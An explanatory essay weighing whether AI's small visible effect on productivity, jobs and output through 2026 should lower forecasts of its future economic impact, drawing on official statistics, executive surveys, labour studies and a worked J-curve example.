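# How much weight should AI's small visible impact so far carry in forecasts of its future?

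## What does it mean to argue from AI's small effects so far?

The current wave of artificial intelligence (AI) reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ widely. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said AI could lift economic growth to between 5 and 10 percent a year. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares projections for the US Congress, expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. *AI is everywhere except in the data* (Ma, 2026) reports both figures.

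Many people choose between forecasts like these by looking at what AI has done already. They observe that its measured effects on output, productivity and jobs are small, and infer that its future effects will be small too, or at least a long way off. This inference is the argument from missing impact.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, made a short version of this argument on 14 February 2026. "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data," he wrote in Apollo's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*, adapting the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark about computers. Slok found no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation. He also found none in the profit margins or expected earnings of large American companies, excluding the seven technology giants at the top of the stock market.

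He then considered whether the effect might just be late, with AI following a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips and later rises. He wrote "Maybe" and "Maybe not." Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains that firms adopting AI first put resources into reorganisation, data infrastructure and integration, so their costs can rise before the benefits arrive. Slok thinks a later rise in productivity depends on what other industries do with the models, because fierce competition among the model builders is driving the price to users towards zero and leaves little value in the product itself.

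So Slok left the timing open. But he wrote that, after three years of ChatGPT with no visible effect in the data, AI would probably make workers more productive in certain industries, not take over their jobs in every industry. He was using three years of statistics to predict what kind of technology AI will be.

### The plainest form

Without its hedges, the argument is that if AI were going to transform the economy, we would see the transformation by now, and since we see little of it, little will come.

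The conclusion follows from the two premises, and few people dispute that the visible effects are small, so the argument's strength depends almost entirely on the "if" sentence. That sentence is vague enough that two people can make the same argument and mean quite different things. They may disagree about how much change counts as a transformation. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has used the term "transformative AI" for software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, while an economist may only be asking whether AI will match the personal computer. "By now" is just as vague, and so is "show", since an effect could be obvious inside a software company but not appear in national accounts.

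Hardly anyone means this argument as a strict proof. Slok, for example, hedged with "it looks like" and "likely". In practice, people treat the lack of a large effect so far as evidence that a large future effect is less probable, without saying how much less.

### The vocabulary

Economists take the prospect of a transformation seriously because many of them think AI looks like a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam is the standard example. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) recall that steam engines first pumped water out of coal mines, then led to railways and steamships, and eventually to standard time, because railways needed a common timetable.

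A technology's spread has two dimensions, which headlines often conflate. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use it at all, and intensity of use is how much of their work they do with it. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites survey estimates that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but that only 5.7 percent of work hours involved it in the middle of that year.

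The diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming usable and being used widely enough to matter. Factory owners gained only a little when they replaced their steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned the factory floor around electric power. Adoption often follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens at a ceiling. Mobile phones followed this curve in rich countries. They were a rare business tool in the 1980s and an ordinary possession twenty years later, and adoption then levelled off because nearly everyone had one.

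The last two terms describe what the statistics measure. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. A bakery that buys a second oven and sells more loaves per hour of work has raised its labour productivity. If it instead gets the extra loaves from the same oven and staff by baking in a more efficient order, it has raised both measures.

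Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used American figures for 2016 to calculate how much driverless vehicles could raise labour productivity. If 1.5 million drivers could do the work that then took 3.5 million, the private economy could produce the same output with 120 million workers instead of 122 million. Labour productivity would rise by 1.7 percent, or 0.17 percent a year if the change took ten years.

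### Four conclusions from one observation

People who agree that AI has had little visible effect so far make at least four very different forecasts, none of which follows from that observation alone.

One forecast is that AI's effects will level off before they matter much. Weak growth so far does not establish this. In US data since 1948, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that labour productivity growth in one ten-year period explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the next. The forecast needs a reason why the gains will stay small, and Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, offers one in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). He writes that the economy has not yet borne out the industry's confidence, and he thinks we would be lucky if AI matched even the brief computer boom around 2000.

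Frey's reason is that checking is a bottleneck task, meaning a task that still needs a person and so limits the gain from automating the work around it. Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model can make up wrong answers that look plausible, so someone with real expertise has to check its output. Frey counts the net gain as the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking it. He cites a prestigious New York law firm that filed a motion full of fabricated citations, which the opposing lawyers caught. His conclusion assumes that checking will stay scarce, expensive and done by people. Frey himself makes it conditional, saying that AI's potential will remain limited until firms, courts, regulators and insurers have built better ways to verify its work.

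Others look at the same figures and conclude that AI will matter a great deal, but later. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and two other economists at the Federal Reserve Board judge that AI has had small effects on jobs and aggregate productivity so far, and they attribute the recent pickup in American productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely, because AI seems to them to have all the features of a general-purpose technology and most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

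Here the extra premise is that the obstacles are temporary. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors name two. Building up enough of the new technology to affect national totals takes time, and so does discovering and paying for the changes in process, skills and organisation that make the technology worth having. Someone has to make those investments, and they have to pay off. Slok later leaned towards this view too. By July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he saw gains at technology companies and attributed the slow progress elsewhere to regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing routines.

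On another reading, AI's small impact so far may be evidence that the models are less able than their test scores suggest. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in Patel's November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* that the models do very well on hard tests, "but the economic impact seems to be dramatically behind". He described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduced a second bug, and when he complained about that one, it brought back the first.

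Sutskever's tentative explanation is that companies design much of their training with the tests in mind, and that what the models learn from it carries over poorly to other work. He compared the models to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice but probably won't have a better career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100.

Inferring that models are weak from AI's small impact assumes that businesses adopt useful technology quickly. If firms take ten years to absorb anything new, economic statistics would be flat whether the models were excellent or poor. The bug story, by contrast, is direct evidence about the models and would count even in a booming economy. Concluding that today's models are weak also doesn't imply that AI's impact will stay small. Sutskever expects AI to spread through the economy and have a very strong impact.

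The last of the four forecasts concerns only the near future: whatever AI does in the long run, dramatic change within a few years is unlikely. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, reports hearing this well before ChatGPT existed. Transformative AI could not be less than five years away, people told him, because AI ought to be raising world output at least a little already if it was going to raise it a lot within a few years. He also heard a version with numbers in it. Anyone who gives even odds to transformative AI by 2032 should give close to even odds to the world economy growing by 8 percent a year by 2025, since progress is typically continuous. (Kokotajlo repeated these arguments in order to dispute them; he thinks AI could pass a point of no return before output moves at all.)

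The argument assumes that AI's effect on growth would be small for years before it became large. Without that gradual rise, there would be no early warning to look for. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, based seven tests on much the same idea in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). If information technology were about to push growth past 20 percent a year, he reasoned, productivity and wages should already be rising faster and capital should be taking a growing share of national income. Five of the tests came out negative. The other two showed trends in the right direction, but so slow that extrapolating them put the date about a century away or later. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now keep a revised list of twelve indicators, *Tracking the economic singularity*, and in July 2026 they saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

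It matters which of these forecasts someone is defending, because some can be true when others are false. A low ceiling and a slow path contradict each other, but a slow path is compatible with the view that the next few years will be undramatic. If firms were leaving very capable models idle, that would invalidate the inference from small effects to weak models, but it wouldn't weaken the expectation of a large effect later.

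### When everything is a delay

The opposite mistake, which is just as easy to make, is to treat every missing effect as a delay. AI then counts as transformative whether or not it shows up in the statistics, and a forecast that no observation can count against is not much use. A writer for INET, the Institute for New Economic Thinking, accuses the heads of AI companies of making "unfalsifiable predictions, untethered from evidence".

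Some promised technologies never arrive. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, who favour delay as the explanation for AI's small effects so far, mention nuclear fusion, which had by then been predicted to be twenty years away for sixty years. They also say their own optimism could fail. If productivity growth never picks up, optimists will have to "mark their beliefs to market", as a trader must revalue a holding at today's price whatever he paid for it. Optimists would be making an error if they never revised their forecasts in this way.

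People who expect AI's gains to follow a J-curve may be tempted to put off saying when those gains will appear. On a J-curve, measured productivity may fall, then stay flat, then rise, so without dates any published figure fits the forecast. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors first offered the lag explanation in 2017, for the machine learning of that time, and economists offer a similar one in 2026 for language models. They may well have been right both times, but someone hearing the explanation again can reasonably ask how long the lag should last.

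In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (2026), Stephen Messer, who founded an AI company, grants that the productivity statistics show almost nothing. He says the right question is when this changes, "Because it does change." That claim alone could never be proved wrong, but Messer also gives a timeline. He writes that computers needed fifteen years to appear in the productivity data and that AI will need five to eight. If the data are still flat after eight years, he will have been wrong.

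## What has AI changed by late 2026, and where is no effect visible?

By the middle of 2026, AI had changed what American companies build and the prices of some goods, but it had affected output per hour and employment much less. In a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly finished in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues report a steep rise in data-centre investment, fast-growing AI companies and higher prices for memory chips. They also judge that AI's effect on national productivity is still small. Economists have argued most about this judgment, partly because the official figures kept changing during the year.

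### Productivity in the whole economy

American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The headline figure of 3.6 percent, from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), is growth over that single quarter, expressed as an annual rate. The change over a full year is the better guide because quarterly rates vary widely. They fell from 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in August.

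According to the August figures, American productivity had grown by 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019. That is clearly faster than the 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, but the same as the average since 1947.

Britain looks similar. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that output per hour there rose 2.5 percent over the year to the third quarter, because output grew by 2 percent while hours worked fell by half a percent. But the statistics office has just changed how it counts hours, and its old method recorded more hours and therefore slower productivity growth.

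### The argument about 2025

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who had helped to develop the lag explanation, wrote in the Financial Times that the AI take-off had become visible. He inferred that output per worker had jumped, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He put productivity growth in 2025 at roughly 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and wrote that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase".

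The output estimate in this calculation was then revised down. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first *Productivity and Costs* release for late 2025 put productivity growth between the fourth quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent, very close to Brynjolfsson's number, and the growth rate of business output in the final quarter at 2.6 percent. Less than three weeks later, the Bureau cut the output figure to 1.5 percent and the productivity figure to 2.5 percent, as FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reported. Productivity for 2025 as a whole was 2.1 percent higher than for 2024, and that was still the official figure in August.

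That was a respectable year, but a slower one than 2024. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a slightly narrower series that covers only private businesses, labour productivity grew by 2.3 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025. The Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) attributes most of the slowdown to total factor productivity, whose growth fell from 1.5 percent to a preliminary 0.8 percent. If AI caused the pickup in productivity growth, the slowdown in 2025 needs an explanation, because the use of AI spread during that year.

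Frey, who expects AI to fall short of the computer boom, prefers a much lower number. In Social Europe he cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that strips out the effect of working people and machines harder, and shows labour productivity growing by only 0.2 percent over the year. Frey compares this with the 1.8 percent annualised rate for the fourth quarter, but the like-for-like comparison is with the 2.5 percent growth over four quarters, nearly all of which the adjustment removes. Such a large adjustment deserves some suspicion, because nobody directly observes how hard a whole economy is working. The San Francisco economists have to estimate it, and one year's result could be well off.

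The timing of the pickup is stronger evidence against a large AI effect. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old and hardly any company had reorganised around it. AI may have helped to keep the growth going, but it can't have started it. Timing also complicates a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate, reported in Rogelberg's (2026) *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*, that productivity has grown by a cumulative 1.9 percent more than expected since ChatGPT appeared. Over three years that would be about 0.6 percentage points a year, which would be substantial if AI were responsible for all of it. But the count starts at the end of a year in which labour productivity fell by 1.6 percent, so some of the excess may be a recovery from that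 fall.

The economist Alex Imas has come to a view similar to Brynjolfsson's. He had written that AI's gains were not yet showing in the national data, but in a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* he said they were beginning to. Brynjolfsson also cautioned that only several more periods of sustained growth could confirm a trend. Growth over four quarters has since been 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 2.1 percent in the third. It has held up, which mildly supports his view, but it has not accelerated.

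Averages for the whole economy could hide a jump in productivity in the industries that use AI most. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) checks for this by sorting industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. The most exposed group includes information, finance, and professional and business services, and the least exposed includes construction and hospitality. Productivity has grown faster in the more exposed industries. A widening gap in growth rates would be a sign of AI's effect, but each group has kept to much the same trend over time, so the faster growth may have causes that predate generative AI.

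The share of business output that goes to workers as pay fell to 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Nordhaus proposed a rising share for capital as one sign of an approaching take-off. The record is a reason to keep watching the series, but the Bureau does not link it to AI, and many other things can lower labour's share, from import competition to the market power of large firms.

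### What executives report about their own firms

National statistics mix AI's effects with everything else that happens in an economy, but researchers can ask executives what AI in particular has done. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such survey, of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University put identical questions to chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers between November 2025 and January 2026 (American Action Forum, *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

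The questions covered whether the firm used AI, how AI had affected its employment and productivity over the past three years, and what the executive expected over the next three. About 69 percent of firms used AI, ranging from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States. Yet 89 percent reported no effect on productivity, and just over 90 percent reported no effect on employment.

Some of those firms saw no effect because they don't use AI. If all the non-users answered "none", the 11 percent of firms that did see a productivity effect make up about one in six of the firms that use AI, so most users still noticed no effect.

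The survey records executives' opinions, and they may not be well placed to know. They used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A finance chief can't easily see that the legal department now drafts contracts a little faster, and might reasonably report "no impact" if the improvement is a few tenths of a percent. The three-year window also starts in late 2022, before most firms had tried AI. So the survey is good evidence that AI had not transformed many firms by the start of 2026, but it is weaker evidence about small gains and doesn't cover anything since January.

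The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, Yotzov and colleagues found, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and would cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Firms' expectations varied widely. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a digest of the survey, roughly 60 percent of firms expect no effect on their headcount, while about 5 percent expect AI to reduce it by more than 5 percent. A productivity gain of 1.4 percent over three years is just under half a percentage point a year, which is several times the Congressional Budget Office's estimate and far below Amodei's.

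A smaller American survey found more positive results. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues questioned nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). Their August column, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, says that executives report positive productivity effects, but that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when explaining productivity improvements to investors, even though the effect is unclear in aggregate data. Executives have an obvious reason to credit AI when talking to investors, so their private answers to a central bank's survey probably deserve more weight.

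### How many use it, and how much

Estimates of adoption differ so widely that a single figure is hard to interpret without its source. The executive survey put adoption at 78 percent of American firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports about 18 percent at the end of 2025, based on the Census Bureau's business survey. In the same Census data, over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, according to Gowder, who summarised Allen's note for the innovation-policy group SSTI.

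The surveys differ in whom they ask and what they ask. The Census Bureau asks about AI use in the previous two weeks. It also counts each business as one firm, whether it is a plumbing business with two employees or a national bank. Soto and colleagues find that larger firms are generally more likely to use AI. The share of firms using AI can therefore be low even when the share of workers using it is high. The rate was still rising when Soto and colleagues wrote in July 2026.

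People use AI for a small share of their working time wherever this has been measured. The executives' 1.5 hours are less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. The survey estimate for mid-2025 is a little higher, with AI assisting 5.7 percent of American work hours, but it is more than a year old. Baslandze and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow", which fits these figures. Such light use is relevant to interpreting the missing productivity gains, because a tool that people use for one hour in twenty can't yet have changed most of what they do in the rest of their time.

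### Jobs, and the youngest workers

AI has had little visible effect on total employment. Soto and colleagues note that American unemployment has stayed moderate by historical standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two national studies, one Danish and one American, that found no discernible link between AI and changes in overall employment.

The best evidence of an effect concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford have tracked American workers through records from the payroll company ADP. Their latest figures, in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), run from November 2022 to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10 percent in the rest. Employment of this age group in the most exposed occupations fell by 19 percent relative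 to less exposed occupations.

The relative decline was 15 percent in data through July 2025 and has since grown, which makes the finding harder to dismiss. Experienced workers in the same occupations also show no comparable drop, which counts against the idea that those occupations are simply in trouble. It doesn't rule the idea out, since a company in trouble often stops hiring beginners before it dismisses anyone.

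Critics accept that young workers have fared badly but dispute whether AI is the cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the trouble in these occupations too early for ChatGPT to have started it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes work by Lambert and Schindler, who studied job postings and new hires in four English-speaking countries from 2017 to 2025 and found that remote work explains the fall in entry-level employment better than AI does. Remote work makes juniors more costly to train, so firms hire fewer of them. But the jobs people can do from home tend to be the jobs a language model can do. The correlation between the two in their data is 0.7, which makes it hard for any study to separate their effects with confidence.

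Data sets also give conflicting results. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Chandar, who found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the government's household survey. Chandar's result and the payroll study can both be right, because a fall among workers aged 22 to 25 can disappear in an average over all ages. The 2026 paper also cites Humlum and Vestergaard, who compared Danish workplaces and concluded that AI adoption was not the main cause of the decline in early-career employment there. The European Central Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attribute most of the weakness in the job market for young workers to the economic cycle and long-running skills mismatches.

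AI has probably kept some young Americans from getting a first job in fields like programming, but nobody has shown how many. Early evidence cited by Soto and colleagues suggests that this happens more through slower hiring than through layoffs. Slower hiring is harder to count, because firms announce layoffs on a particular date but leave almost no record of jobs they never post.

Freelance work changed faster, perhaps because clients can stop buying it without firing anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that writing jobs on one online marketplace fell by 2 percent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. These effects are clear, but the markets are far too small to move national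 employment figures.

### Where the effects are plain

AI's effect on investment is easy to see. Companies worldwide invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024, according to Rogelberg. Carollo and colleagues report that American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has since climbed sharply and will probably climb further. Soto and colleagues found that growth in software, data centres, power facilities and computers together contributed meaningfully to American GDP growth from 2025 to the first quarter of 2026.

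The net contribution is smaller and much less steady. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when an American company buys a server made in Taiwan, the purchase adds to investment and the import subtracts about as much. In quarters when imports of computer equipment rose sharply, they cancelled out much of the gain. Investment is also a cost, and a country can spend heavily on data centres before anyone knows whether the computing will be worth the money.

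The construction boom has pushed up prices. Memory chips have become a constraint on building larger AI systems, and two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard computer memory. Soto and colleagues therefore use Korean export prices to track the cost of memory. Carollo and colleagues find that higher prices for memory, other inputs and software have been enough to raise headline inflation. Slok's remark in February that he saw no AI in the inflation data was soon out of date. But the effect comes from the demand for building AI. If AI were making the rest of the economy much more productive, it should eventually push many prices down.

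AI companies' revenue has also grown very quickly. The firms that make the models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output, according to Carollo and colleagues. Many customers keep paying, but revenue can't show whether they get back more than they spend, because a firm that is still experimenting pays the same price as one that has already used AI to cut its costs.

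AI has become a bigger part of the work in software than in any other trade. In the Census survey, the two American sectors that do the most programming report the highest adoption. These are information and professional services. Anthropic's usage data also show its models doing a great deal of software development. Ma quotes Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who observed that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Brown attributes earlier job cuts in the sector to overhiring during the pandemic. Because the cuts continued while business boomed, he concludes that AI is contributing a lot to productivity growth.

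AI's effect on programmers' speed is less certain. In a randomised trial that Frey cites in Social Europe, experienced developers working on their own projects took 19 percent longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, mostly because of the time they spent prompting, waiting and correcting. Those tools are now very old, so the result should not be used as an estimate for late 2026. It does show that people can use AI heavily without producing more. AI may also be having an early effect on research. Carollo and colleagues think it is already speeding research up, and their examples include the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

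The table sorts these effects by how well the evidence supports them. "Not visible" means the data show no clear sign of an effect, though a small one may exist.

| Effect | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | | |
| Data-centre investment | Sharp rise; imports offset much of the boost to GDP in some quarters | Carollo and colleagues; Soto and colleagues |
| Memory and software prices | Higher, and enough to raise headline inflation | Carollo and colleagues |
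| AI company revenue | A noticeable fraction of software industry output | Carollo and colleagues |
| Freelance writing | Jobs down 2% and earnings down 5.2% on one platform within four months | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| **Disputed** | | |
| AI's part in 2025 productivity growth | Growth of about 2.7% (Brynjolfsson), 2.1% (official) or 0.2% (adjusted for intensity) | Ma; Bureau of Labor Statistics; Social Europe |
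| Jobs for ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations | Down 19% relative to less exposed ones; AI, remote work and the economic cycle are rival causes | *The Capability Transfer*; *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* |
| Productivity inside firms | 89% of executives in four countries see no effect; a smaller US survey finds gains | Yotzov and colleagues; Baslandze and colleagues |
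| Output per software worker | Sector output up and employment down in late 2025; a trial of early-2025 tools found developers slower | Ma; Social Europe |
| **Not visible** | | |
| A take-off in national productivity | Up 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, equal to the average since 1947 | Bureau of Labor Statistics; Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| A widening productivity lead for exposed industries | Faster growth than elsewhere, but on much the same trend as before | Soto and colleagues |
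| Total employment | No discernible link to AI in Danish and American studies | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |

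## Would the statistics show an effect if there were one?

National productivity figures could show an effect of AI only if it were large. Extra growth has to reach about 1.7 percentage points a year and last three years before it clearly exceeds the ordinary ups and downs. AI's likely contribution so far is less than half that.

### How large an effect would stand out

Workers used AI for 5.7 percent of their hours in mid-2025. They reported being 33 percent more productive in each hour they used generative AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025). At that rate, a job that used to take an hour takes 45 minutes. Saving a quarter of the time on 5.7 percent of hours frees about 1.4 percent of all working time. If workers use all of that time to produce more, output per hour rises by about 1.4 percent, or about 0.5 points a year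 over three years.

Productivity growth varies by much more than that from year to year, even without AI. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics index for private nonfarm businesses, output per hour grew by an average of 2.0 percent a year from 1987 to 2024. But it grew by 4.4 percent in 1992 and 0.2 percent in 1993, and it rose 5.5 percent in 2020 before falling 1.6 percent in 2022. The standard deviation of annual growth, a measure of how far a typical year lies from the average, is about 1.45 percentage points.

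Averaging over three years cancels some of this variation. If the years were independent, the average would have a standard error of 1.45 divided by the square root of three, or 0.84 points. Good and bad years tend to cluster, so the actual three-year averages vary a little more, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. They range from 0.4 to 3.7 percent.

An effect of 0.5 points is slightly more than half a standard error, so a three-year average would be that far above its trend by chance alone more than a quarter of the time.

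An effect of 3 percentage points would be hard to miss. It would raise average growth to 5 percent a year, and no three-year stretch since 1987 comes close to that. Even added to the weakest three years in the series, it would have produced growth of about 3.4 percent. Actual growth from 2023 to 2025 averaged 2.5 percent. The data are therefore strong evidence against a large effect now, but hardly any evidence against a small one.

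The table shows results for different inputs. As a rule of thumb, an effect can be distinguished from noise once it reaches about two standard errors, which here is 1.7 points a year, or just over 5 percent in total.

| Assumption | Total gain in output per hour | Points a year over three years | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% of work assisted, 25% of the time saved | 1.4% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
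| 2.2% of all hours saved (workers' own estimate, 2026) | 2.2% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The same, but only half the saved time becomes output | 1.1% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 15% of work assisted, 25% of the time saved | 3.9% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 34% of work assisted, 25% of the time saved | 9.3% | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the 2.2 percent estimate and puts the share of assisted hours at 6.3 percent by the second quarter of 2026. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, measures the saving by asking people how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The 2.2 percent is higher than a quarter of 6.3 percent because the assisted hours people report are the ones they still work. At a saving of 25 percent, each of those hours replaces an hour and twenty minutes of work without AI. By the same reasoning,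 the 1.4 percent in the first example should be nearer 1.9 percent, which is still far too small to see.

A survey of executives by Baslandze and colleagues suggests effects of a similar size. Imas reports that the answers imply productivity gains in 2025 of about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services, and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

All these estimates assume that people correctly judge how much time they save. That is doubtful, because the developers who worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools in early 2025 believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Most importantly, the estimates also assume that saved time becomes output. A programmer who writes code faster but still waits two days for a colleague to review it has saved time without delivering anything sooner.

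The calculation also needs a baseline for how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Productivity grew by about 2.4 percent a year over the three years before June 2026, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). That leaves 0.9 points to explain if the baseline is the 2010s, but only 0.4 if it is the average of 2.0 percent since 1987. The 0.5-point difference between these answers is as large as the whole effect in the first example.

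AI's effect will only slowly become easier to detect. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, an August 2026 commentary on how the Federal Reserve should study AI, reports that experts expect workers to use AI for roughly 18 percent of their hours by 2030. If AI still saves a quarter of the time on the extra hours, the increase from 6.3 percent would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth over four years, roughly one standard error. AI use could almost triple and the national figures might still look ordinary, unless the time saved per hour of use also grew.

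Statistical models for detecting lasting shifts in growth give similarly uncertain results. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model that sorts history into periods of high and low growth and estimates which kind the economy is in. With data to the end of 2025, the estimated probability of a high-growth period was 57 percent based on labour productivity but 21 percent based on total factor productivity. The model also gave an uncertain result with data ending in 1997, when the computer boom had already begun.

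Researchers can detect smaller effects by comparing industries or workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, as Imas describes it, followed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings, hours and wages. National data are much too coarse for that. But the result covers only pay and hours, so the study would not have detected a rise in output if employers had kept the proceeds.

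### The productivity J-curve

So far the calculation has treated the official figures as noisy but correct on average. The productivity J-curve is a reason to think they could be too low for several years in a row. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) starts from the fact that a company adopting a general-purpose technology has to make investments that statisticians don't count, such as developing new procedures, retraining staff and teaching managers what the technology is good for. These intangible investments use up working hours now and yield output later.

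Take an imaginary firm whose 100 employees each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. It adopts an AI system and, for two years, takes five employees off production to rewrite procedures and train their colleagues. (The price of the software is left out here.)

| Year | Employees in production | Measured output | Measured output per employee | Output including the uncounted investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
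| Before | 100 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $10.0 million |
| 1 | 95 | $9.5 million | $95,000 | $10.0 million |
| 2 | 95 | $9.5 million | $95,000 | $10.0 million |
| 3 | 100 | $10.8 million | $108,000 | $10.8 million |

In year 1, measured productivity falls by 5 percent because statisticians count the hours of the five employees but not what they made. By the end of year 2, the firm owns new procedures and skills that cost $1 million to develop but appear on no balance sheet. In year 3, the five return to production and the new methods raise everyone's output by 8 percent. Measured productivity rises by 14 percent, from $95,000 to $108,000 per employee.

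That jump exaggerates the improvement. Much of it comes from five people returning to their old jobs, and some of the rest is the return on an asset nobody recorded. If $1 million worth of procedures and skills must earn $300,000 a year to cover its cost and depreciation, then only $500,000 of the extra $800,000 is a true gain in total factor productivity. The official figures understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, which gives the curve its J shape.

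Year 2 is also instructive. The firm is still investing heavily, and its measured productivity is still 5 percent too low, but measured growth is zero, which is correct. Hidden investment distorts the growth rate only while it is rising or falling relative to the stock of capital. In the model of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the amount by which official statistics understate growth is the product of three things:

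hidden growth = (uncounted dollars per counted dollar of investment) × (counted investment as a share of output) × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

This formula gives a rough estimate of how much growth the statistics could be missing because of AI. Liberty Street Economics puts the major AI firms' capital commitments in 2025 at roughly $300 billion, about 1 percent of American GDP. If investment on this scale grew 40 percentage points faster than the capital stock, and each counted dollar came with two uncounted ones, the statistics would understate growth by 0.8 percentage points a year, enough to hide the whole effect in the first example.

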